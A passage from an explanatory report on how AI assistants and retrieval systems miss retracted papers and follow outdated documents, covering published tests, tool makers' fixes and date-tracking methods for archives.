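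An error rate of about 0.057% sounds negligible, but retractions are also rare. Suppose that a collection has 100,000 papers and that journals have retracted 200 of them. At the three models' combined rates, a model would recognise 15% of the retracted papers, or about 30, and wrongly accuse about 57 of the sound ones. The share of its accusations that were correct would be

$$\frac{30}{30+57}\approx 0.34.$$

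It would also miss 170 retractions. The true figures would probably be worse, because the 15% comes from famous papers.

False alarms were much more common in a study by Konradin Metze and colleagues, as reported in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. The list had 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with very many retractions, 50 of his papers that still stand, and 32 by other authors named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. I suspect the author's reputation partly influenced their answers.

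The answers also changed over time. When the researchers asked seven of the chatbots again three months later, some now described papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. Some of the chatbots, such as Copilot, can search the web, so the study may have measured some lookup as well as recall.

### Reading a notice in the input

Models do much better when the text they are given includes the retraction notice and the question makes it relevant. Two of the abstracts that Thelwall and colleagues originally submitted to GPT-4o-mini turned out to be retraction notices, and the model gave those papers average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers left both out of their results. In the 2026 test, three of the supposedly sound papers had "RETRACTED:" in their titles. When the models received the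 full text, eight of their nine answers about these papers were right.

Gracia ran a larger reading test, using EU laws instead of papers. Five models saw the original and officially corrected versions of 59 passages and had to choose the one that applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When labels showed the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right 65% of the time. The labelled task was easy, but it shows that a clear status label can be enough for a capable model.

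AI systems can miss a retraction when asked only to summarise a paper. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, uploaded two versions of a retracted paper to several AI products, one unmarked and the other with "RETRACTED" in bold across the page. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM summarised even the stamped version without a warning. The products tended to notice the stamp only when he asked explicitly whether the paper was retracted. He used a single paper, so the result may not be typical, but it suggests that putting a notice in the document isn't enough. A system should pass the retraction status to the model separately and instruct the model to use it.

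### Looking the status up

Tay also tried research tools on two retracted papers from 2020. One, about mentoring in science, was famous, and both Elicit and Ai2 Scholar QA reported its retraction. The other had attracted one Retraction Watch post and one short comment on PubPeer, a site where readers criticise papers. Ai2 Scholar QA summarised that paper without a warning. It may have detected the famous retraction only because later articles discussed it. The "deep research" modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the open web at length, reported both retractions.

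Another tool, Undermind, missed the famous retraction but caught the obscure one. Tay traced the difference to Undermind's records, which had "RETRACTED" in the title of the obscure paper but not the famous one. This supports NISO's rule about titles, but recording a retraction isn't always enough. The search page of another tool, scite, marked the mentoring paper as retracted, but its AI assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction.

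Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. Each question asked which study had reached a certain conclusion, so a good answer would name the paper and mention its retraction. GPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and recognised the retraction in 46. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and recognised the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, mainly because it invented references in 82 answers. None of the models described any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

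That test combines recall with lookup, and it may overstate how well the models notice retractions. The researchers found the 93 papers by searching the medical database PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so every paper had a clear label that a web search could find.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested all three abilities together in nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it was retracted and why. They asked every question twice.

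| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Questions where the repeat answer got a different mark (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

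The three tools at the bottom are the ones sold for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on their own databases and don't update them often enough. The marking was strict about wording, so an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that it was retracted counted as wrong. It was lenient on the overview questions, which a tool passed if it left the paper out for any reason, including never finding it. The last question also revealed the answer to the one before. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little, but the gap between the general chatbots and the research tools is probably real.

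Journalists found a similar problem in research tools, using a test that comes closer to measuring lookup alone. Weikuan Gu and colleagues had earlier asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues give a much higher figure for Gu's study, with unacknowledged use of retracted work in more than 70% of prompts. In June 2025 the magazine put questions based on the same 21 papers to four search tools. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 Scholar QA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction.

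### What tool makers changed

Consensus made the clearest improvement. Its cofounder, Christian Salem, told MIT Technology Review that until recently its search engine had lacked good retraction data. The company began combining data from publishers, other data suppliers, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the 21 papers, down from 18. This didn't require training the language model on retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues were collecting answers during the same months, so some of the answers behind their poor result for Consensus may predate the change.

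The other companies did less. Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted and was still adding sources of retraction data. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes Ai2 Scholar QA, said its tool didn't detect or remove retracted papers automatically. Perplexity said it had never claimed to be completely accurate. Tay found that Scopus AI, the assistant for the Scopus catalogue, already left retracted papers out of its results.

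Leaving out retracted papers is a sensible default for a tool that gathers evidence, but less so for a general assistant, whose users may want to know what those papers claimed. Labenbacher and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend that general assistants state the retraction clearly instead.

Both approaches depend on complete data. Ivan Oransky, who cofounded Retraction Watch, doesn't call its database comprehensive, because keeping accurate records takes a lot of manual work. Publishers also use labels such as "correction" and "expression of concern" in different ways. NISO warns that legal restrictions can stop a publisher from recording misconduct as the reason for a retraction, so the absence of a misconduct tag doesn't rule out misconduct. An assistant that finds no notice should therefore treat the paper as unflagged rather than confirmed.

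### Newer models

Most of these results come from old systems. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and the newest models in the tests of retracted papers, GPT-5 and GPT OSS, came out in August 2025. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of the leading models of late 2026 with web search. I expect them to be considerably better at finding retractions, since the deep-research modes of 2025 could already find an obscure one. But better search won't help a product that never uses it, and a model's training data can't include a retraction that happened after training ended.

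The most recent evidence is anecdotal. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a peer-reviewed study as "the most directly relevant" but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. The study was by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher whose work was discredited after critics found duplicated text and problems with his data. Of the study's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction.

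They got a similar result when they asked about TIGIT, a molecule that helps regulate the immune system. ChatGPT offered a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", though the journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. McIntosh and Agrawal don't say whether ChatGPT searched the web, so it may not have searched, or it may have searched and missed the notice. Two examples are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that the problem persisted after the criticism of 2025. Missing the soy paper's retraction was particularly bad, since the retraction was more than nine years old and the paper's author was notorious.

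An organisation that stores scientific papers can check for retractions without waiting for better models. Tay recommends that software extract the DOI from an uploaded PDF, look it up in a retraction database and warn the user if the paper has been retracted, even if the PDF isn't marked. The software could run the same check on every paper in an archive, and should repeat it regularly because a journal may retract a paper years after somebody saved it. No outside database covers the organisation's own reports, so the software can check those only if staff give each report an identifier and keep a register of withdrawals.

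## What models do when the retrieved document is out of date

An assistant that misses a retraction can still give the right answer if its model learned in training that the paper's claim is wrong. Whether it does depends on how the model handles a knowledge conflict, in which a document contradicts either what the model learned in training or another document. Researchers first studied these conflicts using invented contradictions, and more recently using documents that were once correct.

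### How a conflict test works

In the simplest design, researchers ask a model questions without any documents and keep the questions it answers correctly. They then ask those questions again with a document that supports a different answer, and count how often the model switches. Longpre and colleagues created such documents in 2021 by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. In 2024 Xie and colleagues found that large models followed coherent evidence even when it contradicted what they had learned in training, as Pham and Tran recount in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026).

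A superseded document is harder to handle than an invented contradiction. The invented claim was never true, so a perfect assistant would always reject it, but a superseded document is still the right source for questions about its own period. It also looks more plausible, because experts once gave the old advice and the model may have read it many times in training.

### Documents that used to be right

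In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 "reversals", cases in which established knowledge had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but official advice later moved away from this. In 2024, the US Supreme Court decided that judges no longer had to defer to federal agencies as its *Chevron* ruling had required for four decades.

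Each case has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a dated document supporting each answer. In the standard format, each document is a single line with a year and a recommended approach.

The poisoning rate $P$ measures how often the outdated document spoils a right answer:

$$P=\frac{\text{questions right without a document but wrong with the outdated one}}{\text{questions right without a document}}$$

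Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself. When it also received the outdated document, it got 58 of those 64 wrong, so $P = 58/64 \approx 0.91$. $P$ excludes the other 23 questions because the model hadn't answered them correctly by itself. An AI judge marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
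|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. The largest Llama model had the highest poisoning rate in medicine and the lowest in software.

These figures come from a prompt that told the model, after the document, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". Ahmed and colleagues ran the medical questions on the two smaller models with and without this instruction. Without it, the outdated document led Qwen to change 37% of its right answers to wrong ones, and Llama 30%. With it, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and prevented no errors. Describing the document as the "most current" one raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% when the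 prompt had no instruction, but had no clear effect on Llama. The instruction generally made less difference in the other three domains. In law, for example, Llama's rate rose only from 17% to 20%.

The researchers also ran a stress test on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. Without documents, it answered 92–100% of the questions correctly, depending on the domain. Adding one outdated document made 74 of its 83 correct medical answers wrong (89%). The rates were 26% in law, 13% in platform policy and 11% in software, from much smaller samples. Ahmed and colleagues don't state the prompt for this test separately, but they used the follow instruction across their behavioural tests, so it probably applied here too. The 89% therefore probably describes a capable model that was told to trust the document, and the rate without that instruction could be much lower.

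Developers have a good reason to instruct models to follow retrieved documents. When the researchers kept this instruction but replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones, each of the six open models they tested answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. The current documents also corrected 97–100% of the answers each model had got wrong without them. The instruction therefore helps or harms depending on whether the search finds a current or an outdated document, and the models did little to tell the two apart.

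### The same document on two dates

A model could get a low $P$ by distrusting every document, which would make it useless in an archive. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran another test on 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document twice and changed only the evaluation date, which is when the question is supposed to arise. One date fell within the document's validity interval, the period when its advice applied, and the other fell after it. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one.

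The applicability gap $G$ is the rate at which a model gives the old answer while the document is valid, minus the rate at which it gives that answer afterwards:

$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{superseded}}$$

Suppose a model gives the old answer to 45 of the 50 questions while the documents are valid, and to 39 after they lapse. The gap between the two rates is $0.90 - 0.78 = 0.12$. A perfect model would have a gap of $1 - 0 = 1$. A model that always follows the document would have a gap of $1 - 1 = 0$, and so would a model that never does, because both rates would be 0.

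The researchers compared three versions of the prompt. The first included only the dates. The other two also had a sentence or a small table showing when the old recommendation stopped applying.

| Model | $G$, dates only | $G$, end of validity in a sentence | $G$, end of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
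| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt included only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one on 6 of the 50 questions. When the prompt included the end of validity, the model switched on all 50. The smaller models improved much less.

This result is limited evidence about the models' judgement. A publication date shows how old a recommendation is, but not whether anyone has replaced it, so a model that had never learned of a reversal could hardly do well with publication dates alone. Once the prompt included the date a recommendation stopped being valid, the model only had to compare two dates. The result is still very useful to people who run archives. For NIST's old guide to buying security products, the system should give the model the date NIST withdrew it, August 2018, which is much more informative than its publication year, 2000.

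Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models to see how the evaluation date affected the answer. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called an internal state, at each position in the text. The researchers used activation patching, which means copying a state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They copied the state at the evaluation date from a prompt in which the document was still valid into one in which it had lapsed. In Qwen2.5-72B, this moved the choice towards the old answer by 23.08 logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Changing the date itself moved it by 23.07. Copying the state at the document's own date instead barely moved the choice.

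The close match is not surprising, because the researchers copied the state at the first layer, where it contains little more than the date. In later layers, the components that carried the effect also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number passed a threshold. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare things rather than a specific ability to detect outdated evidence, which would explain why they need to be told when the evidence stops being valid. This analysis covered at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers correctly.

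### When the correction is in the input too

A search may well return both the old finding and its replacement. To test this case, Ouyang and colleagues compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, picked out sentences in which a fact had changed, and had language models turn these into 96,124 questions. Each question has a current answer and an outdated one, with a passage supporting each.

The experiments used 10,000 of the questions. Every prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. A right answer scored 1, admitting to not knowing scored 0, and a wrong or misleading answer scored −1. The table compares average scores, in percent, for seven-passage prompts with and without an outdated passage. The outdated passage replaces one of the distractors, which resemble the question but don't help to answer it, and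 the prompts are otherwise the same.

| Model | Current passage and six distractors | Current passage, outdated passage and five distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 | 33.4 |

Even the best of the three models scored 24 points lower, and its rate of wrong or misleading answers rose from 4.6% to 15.9%. When the search found only the outdated passage, the models often gave confident wrong answers. When it found neither the outdated nor the current version, they more often answered "I don't know."

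The order of the passages also affected scores, but the better order differed between models. Given only the current and outdated passages, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.9 with the newest first and 61.0 with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.8 with the newest first and 61.5 with the oldest first. A developer who sorted passages by date to help one model could therefore sharply lower another's score. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that their outdated passages are mostly earlier versions of the same article, and so are very similar to one another. Real outdated documents come from many sources and vary more.

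AI agents that save notes between sessions build up a small archive, in which an old note can contradict a newer one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a study of such agents, used an even more tightly controlled swap. It gave a model numbered statements and a rule that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. The test used 74 questions on which an old statement and a newer one disagreed. In one condition, the model saw the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the old statement took the place of an unrelated one.

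Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition but only 33 (44.6%) in the second. Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer model, fell from 74 to 65 (87.8%). In all 50 cases where the swap made a correct answer wrong, the model chose the old statement, although it had also been given the newer one and the rule.

Retrieving more evidence didn't help either. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved statements from 64 tokens (words or parts of words) to 512, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the input always included the newest statement.

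The test has a serious weakness as evidence about outdated findings. Most of its "obsolete" statements are true in the real world, and its "updates" are false. One update makes Harare the capital of France, so a model that answers "Paris" counts as choosing the outdated fact. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been relying on their training rather than on the older statement, and they suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names or with the order of the statements reversed.

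Another option is to improve the search so that the old document is less likely to reach the model. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with a collection that had one current and two outdated documents for each question. A re-ranker, which reorders search results before the model sees them, gave equal weight to a document's similarity to the question and its recency:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\cos\theta + r}{2} + \frac{I}{10}$$

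Here $\cos\theta$ is the cosine similarity, and $r$ runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The small bonus $I$ is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about replacing earlier advice, and 0 otherwise. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law. For GPT-4o in medicine, the rate fell from 62% to 53%, so more than half of the answers were still wrong. The benefit was small without dates, and with incorrect dates the re-ranker never chose the current document.

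Favouring new documents can push current ones out of the top results even when the dates are right. In the mock search engine that Ouyang and colleagues built, discounting old documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%. It also reduced the share with the current document in the top five from 87% to 70%. More careful ways to use time in a search depend on knowing when each finding stopped applying.

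### Recognising an old document and using it anyway

Asking models to check each document's status did not reliably separate old medical recommendations from new ones in a test by Ahmed and colleagues. They showed their two smaller models the old and new recommendations in separate prompts and asked whether each was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B called 76 of the outdated documents uncertain and only one superseded.

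These labels had little influence on later answers. When instructed to follow the document, Llama incorrectly answered 35 of the 53 questions it could otherwise answer, although it had labelled every one of those documents superseded. The comparison is a little unfair because Llama gave the label and the answer in separate prompts, so it did not have the label when it answered. But many real systems would have the same problem if one component checked documents and another wrote the answer without receiving the result.

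Ouyang and colleagues found a related pattern when both passages were in the input. They checked whether each model could recognise the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated, and compared this with its answers. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were:

| What the model recognised | Right answers | Wrong or misleading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | 93% | 4% |
| Only that the current passage was current | 76% | 23% |
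| Only that the outdated passage was outdated | 52% | 36% |
| Neither | 25% | 73% |

Answers were clearly best when the model recognised both the old passage and its replacement, although this may be partly because those questions were easier. The third row is more worrying, because the model gave a wrong or misleading answer more than a third of the time when it identified the old passage as outdated but didn't recognise the replacement. A status check should therefore lead to a definite action, such as removing the document from the evidence or searching for its successor.

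### Follow the document, trust the model or weigh both

Researchers disagree about what a model should do by default when a document contradicts its own knowledge. The case for following the document is that a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models without documents and found that nearly all were close to perfect on medical reversals that had been settled for years. Accuracy was lower on recent reversals, which people most need to look up, ranging from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

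In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised users to add glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke from a forum. This is the best-known case against following the retrieved document. Pham and Tran use it to show that an answer can be faithful to its source even when the model could have answered correctly without it. Some methods therefore have the model answer mainly from memory, but they lose the information in good documents.

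Pham and Tran argue that any rule fixed in advance is a mistake, because the right choice depends on how often the documents are right. Call this share $\pi$. A system scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a fixed rule scores $S(1)$ on average when the document is right and $S(0)$ when it is wrong, its overall score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0).$$

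The expected score is a straight line in $\pi$, the share of documents that are right. In their experiments, a plain system built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7 points out of 100 with right evidence and −19.1 with wrong evidence. In an archive where three quarters of the documents were right, it would score $0.75 \times 55.7 - 0.25 \times 19.1 \approx 37$. If only a quarter were right, it would score about −0.4, and the organisation would do slightly better with a system that always declined to answer. A system given $\pi$ can adjust its behaviour to it, so it can do at least as well as any fixed rule.

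Bayes' rule can be used to weigh a single conflict between the model and a retrieved document. Suppose that in past disagreements, the archive's documents have been right twice as often as the model, so the prior odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the document. Now suppose the model gives the same answer every time it is asked, and that such consistency is four times as likely when the model is right as when the document is. The odds become $2 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, or 2 to 1 in favour of the model. The numbers are invented, but they show why the system needs both a prior and evidence about the case at hand.

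The size of a disagreement between a model and a document doesn't show which is right. AdaCAD, an existing method, pushes an answer further towards the document the more the document changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran tested it on GRACE, a set of questions that they pair with right, missing, wrong or mixed evidence. They gave the model wrong evidence for 267 questions that it could answer by itself. The plain system got 20% of them wrong, and AdaCAD got 70% wrong. When the evidence was right, AdaCAD had the highest score of any method.

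The paper's own system prompts the model six times to write down what it learned in training about the facts in the document, and treats statements that recur as more reliable. It then weighs the candidate answers using a value of $\pi$ that the user sets, and gives no answer unless one candidate has a probability above one half. On GRACE, it scored 45.3 with one model and 35.0 with another, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives.

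The new system did less well on outside tests. ClashEval, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of questions with mostly altered documents. When both ran on Llama, a method that ignored the document and declined to answer 62% of the time beat the new system on ClashEval. With the other model, the new system scored 2.0 and the plain system scored 11.4 on a set of questions about housing law, for which the model's own knowledge was poor. Pham and Tran had predicted little gain when the model lacks knowledge of the subject.

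The argument against fixed rules is convincing, but to use the method an organisation would have to estimate $\pi$, which it could do by checking a sample of its old findings by hand. A single figure for the whole archive would still be too crude, since a ten-year-old staff list is almost certainly out of date but a soil survey of the same age may be fine.

The evidence is unsettled on how models treat facts that change often, for which it would be natural to trust old documents less. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examines two datasets, DYNAMICQA and MULAN, which had led to opposite conclusions about whether a document in the input can correct a model's outdated knowledge.

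### From public facts to internal assessments

Most of these tests use short documents about public facts. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, criticise earlier tests for relying on famous people and organisations that models memorise easily. An internal assessment, by contrast, may have 60 pages and many findings, some of them conditional, and the model will usually have no knowledge of its own to check them against.

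This last difference means that $P$ can't be measured. Without documents, a model asked about the dam in the spillway example could only guess, so there would be no right answers for Report A to turn into wrong ones. The danger is probably greater, though, because Wu and colleagues found that models follow a document more readily when their own knowledge is weak. If a search finds only Report A, the model will have no knowledge of its own that contradicts the 1-in-1,000-year figure. If it finds both Report A and Review B, the model should at least not favor the old figure because it is familiar, as the models in the agent-memory test probably did.

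*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this situation, built from 568 synthetic facts about companies, such as how far a grocery chain had cut its food waste. No model could have learned them in training. Each question comes with several documents, including a correct one, an outdated one, one with false information and an irrelevant one. The outdated documents are in the present tense and carry no label such as "archived". The system stores their dates but doesn't show them to the model, which can see a date only if the text includes one.

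Li and colleagues also propose a method that gives more weight to documents that seem to contain an answer and lead the model to predict its next words confidently. It beat the alternatives in 28 of 30 comparisons across this test and others. But an outdated document also contains an answer, worded just as firmly, so the method seems better suited to filtering out irrelevant or tentatively worded documents than to finding the one that still applies.

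Another company test, *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), includes questions built from pairs of nearly identical documents, one of which supersedes the other. A system has to find both and work out which one is current.

The best evidence on long official documents comes from Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026). *Time Present and Time Past* tests nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. The documents have up to 169 pages, and later ones amend earlier ones. Without documents, the models averaged 25–35%, so they knew fairly little about the subject. The best average was 68.5% with the right documents in the input and 58% with ordinary retrieval.

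The models were good at finding a value in a single document and much worse at deciding which version applied. With retrieval, the best model correctly answered 94% of the questions that depended on one document. When the question gave a date and the model had to choose among several amendments, the best result was 67% with retrieval and 75% with the full documents. Retrieval did particularly badly when a question required the whole history of a rule. GPT-5.2 put a series of changes in the right order 66% of the time with the full documents but only 31% with retrieval, because the search often missed some of the changes.

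Sobhani and colleagues also tested what happens when a user pastes the wrong version of a rule into the prompt. Even with the right documents alongside it, no model answered correctly more than 28% of the time. Answers needed both the right meaning and the right dates to count as correct, but partial credit would have added only a few points. A staff member who quotes an old report while asking about it could cause the same failure, even if the search retrieves the right documents.

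It's hard to say whether an internal archive would be easier or harder for models than the customs documents. Those documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, which most archives don't. But a customs amendment specifies the rule it replaces and the date it takes effect, while an internal review may omit both. Several leading models of late 2026 are also stronger than any in these studies and may choose between versions more reliably.

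None of the tests with long documents covers findings that become invalid without an explicit correction. *STALE* (2026) comes closest. It tests whether an AI agent notices that a new observation has made one of its memories obsolete when the two are worded differently and neither mentions the other. In the dam's archive, a memo about diverting a river upstream could similarly undermine a flood estimate without containing the words "flood" or "spillway".

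An organisation could learn more from a small test on its own archive than from any of these averages. Staff would pick perhaps 50 findings they know are superseded, and put the same question to the assistant with the old document alone, with the old and new documents, and with the old document plus a line on when it stopped applying. They should ask about dates before and after the change, which gives a version of $G$ that works even when the model knows nothing about the subject. When the assistant has only the lapsed document, it should answer a question about the present by saying that the archive has no current figure. The test by Ahmed and colleagues couldn't show whether a model would say this, because it always offered the current answer as one of two choices.

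## Working out whether an old finding still applies

Large models handled outdated advice well when the prompt included the date the advice stopped applying, but adding only the publication date made little difference. Few archives store the date a finding stopped applying, so staff or software have to record it for each finding, or estimate it where no record exists.

### Four dates for one finding

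An archive needs to keep four things apart:

- the period when the facts held, which is the finding's validity interval
- the date when somebody wrote the document
- the date when the document entered the archive
- the date when a later record superseded the finding.

The dates on which a document is finished and filed can be years apart. Suppose the dam's reviewers finished Review B in 2021 but nobody filed it until 2023. Emergency planners who searched the archive in 2022 would have found only Report A. If the system stored only the date on each document's cover, an inquiry might wrongly conclude that the planners had ignored Review B.

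*Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005) uses a payroll example to explain the problem. A company pays an employee $100 a day from 1 January and runs its payroll at that rate on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that his rate rose to $211 on 15 February. On 4 April it learns that the rate actually rose to $255. If someone now asks what his rate was on 25 February, the answer is $255. In late March the company would have answered $211, a rate that never applied. A tax inspector may also want to know what the company believed the rate was when it paid him, which was $100.

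Bitemporal records handle such cases by keeping two timelines, one for when a fact held in the world and one for when the system contained it. Database researchers call these valid time and transaction time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends four timestamps for each record in an AI agent's memory. "Valid from" and "valid to" cover the world, and "recorded at" and "superseded at" cover the system. To find out what the system contained on date $k$ about the world on date $w$, a search returns the records for which

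$$\text{valid from} \le w < \text{valid to} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{recorded at} \le k < \text{superseded at}.$$

An empty end date means the period is still running. The date of writing needs its own field, since a document may enter the archive long after it was written.

If staff filed each of the dam's reports in the year they received it, the records would be:

| Flood the spillway can pass | Source | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded | Superseded |
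|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-1,000-year | Report A | 2019 | – | 2019 | 2021 |
| 1-in-200-year | Review B | 2019 | – | 2021 | – |

The same two rows answer three different questions:

| Question | $w$ | $k$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the spillway pass now? | 2026 | 2026 | 1-in-200 |
| What did we believe in 2020? | 2020 | 2020 | 1-in-1,000 |
| What could it really pass in 2020? | 2020 | 2026 | 1-in-200 |

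B's figure starts in 2019 because the flow data behind A was wrong from the beginning. If the data had been right and the river had changed in 2021, the answer to the last question would be 1-in-1,000.

Software can easily lose this distinction between an error and a change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that each update fill in the old record's "valid to" date and add a new record. This works when somebody moves a deadline. But if software entered 2021 as Report A's "valid to" date, the archive would imply that the spillway could pass a 1-in-1,000-year flood until the reviewers checked the calculation.

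The table also can't show what the emergency planners assumed in 2022. Review B was in the archive by then, so a search with $k = 2022$ returns 1-in-200, but the planners used A's figure. The second timeline reconstructs only what the archive contained, which may differ from what each person had read. Fowler points out that companies needing to explain old bills are often better off saving a detailed trace of each calculation. For the same reason, the emergency plan should state which figure the planners used and where they got it.

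Old records often have no entry date. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a search system with both timelines, treats a fact without an entry date as always known. This is convenient for answering questions, but an inquiry into who knew what should treat the date as unknown.

### Letting software retire old findings

Filling in these dates by hand is slow, so developers have tried to automate it. One method is to compare each new statement with the stored ones and look for contradictions. Similarity scores are little help with this, because changing "port 8000" to "port 8080", for example, alters a sentence less than rewording it does. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the cosine similarity of 22 contradictory pairs of statements and 32 pairs that said the same thing in different words. The contradictions scored 0.81 on average and the restatements 0.80.

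Yadav's system, MemStrata, instead breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as a service, its port and 8080. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, the system retires the old value. Yadav tested this on four sets of 20 to 30 invented changes to software. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15–40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0–3% of the time with MemStrata.

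The comparison favours MemStrata, Yadav's own product. The old and new statements had no dates and differed only in the value, so ordinary retrieval could not reliably identify the later one. The statements also followed simple templates. Yadav acknowledges that extracting facts from messier text is the harder problem, and an assessment with conditions and exceptions would be much messier.

An archive may not need very detailed records. *Presentation, Not Mechanism* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of storing claims from sources such as software discussions and Wikipedia histories. One was a detailed ledger that recorded whether each claim replaced, refined or contradicted another. Another only marked claims as live or dead. The most revealing questions were about values that had changed and then changed back, such as a timeout that went from 30 seconds to 60 and back.

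On these questions, the model scored 18 percentage points higher with the detailed ledger than with a plain list of claims. When the researchers kept the ledger's layout but switched off its status labels, about 16 of the 18 points remained, so most of the gain came from the clearer, time-ordered layout. With the simple live-or-dead mark, the model scored about 9 points higher than with the layout alone. Jiang and colleagues also found that a system must keep its dead claims to answer questions about earlier values. Most archives could sensibly start by marking superseded findings, arranging entries clearly in date order, and deleting nothing.

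### Estimating validity from age

Most old documents will have no recorded end date. An organisation can still estimate how likely a finding is to have lasted, using the same curve that physicists use for radioactive decay:

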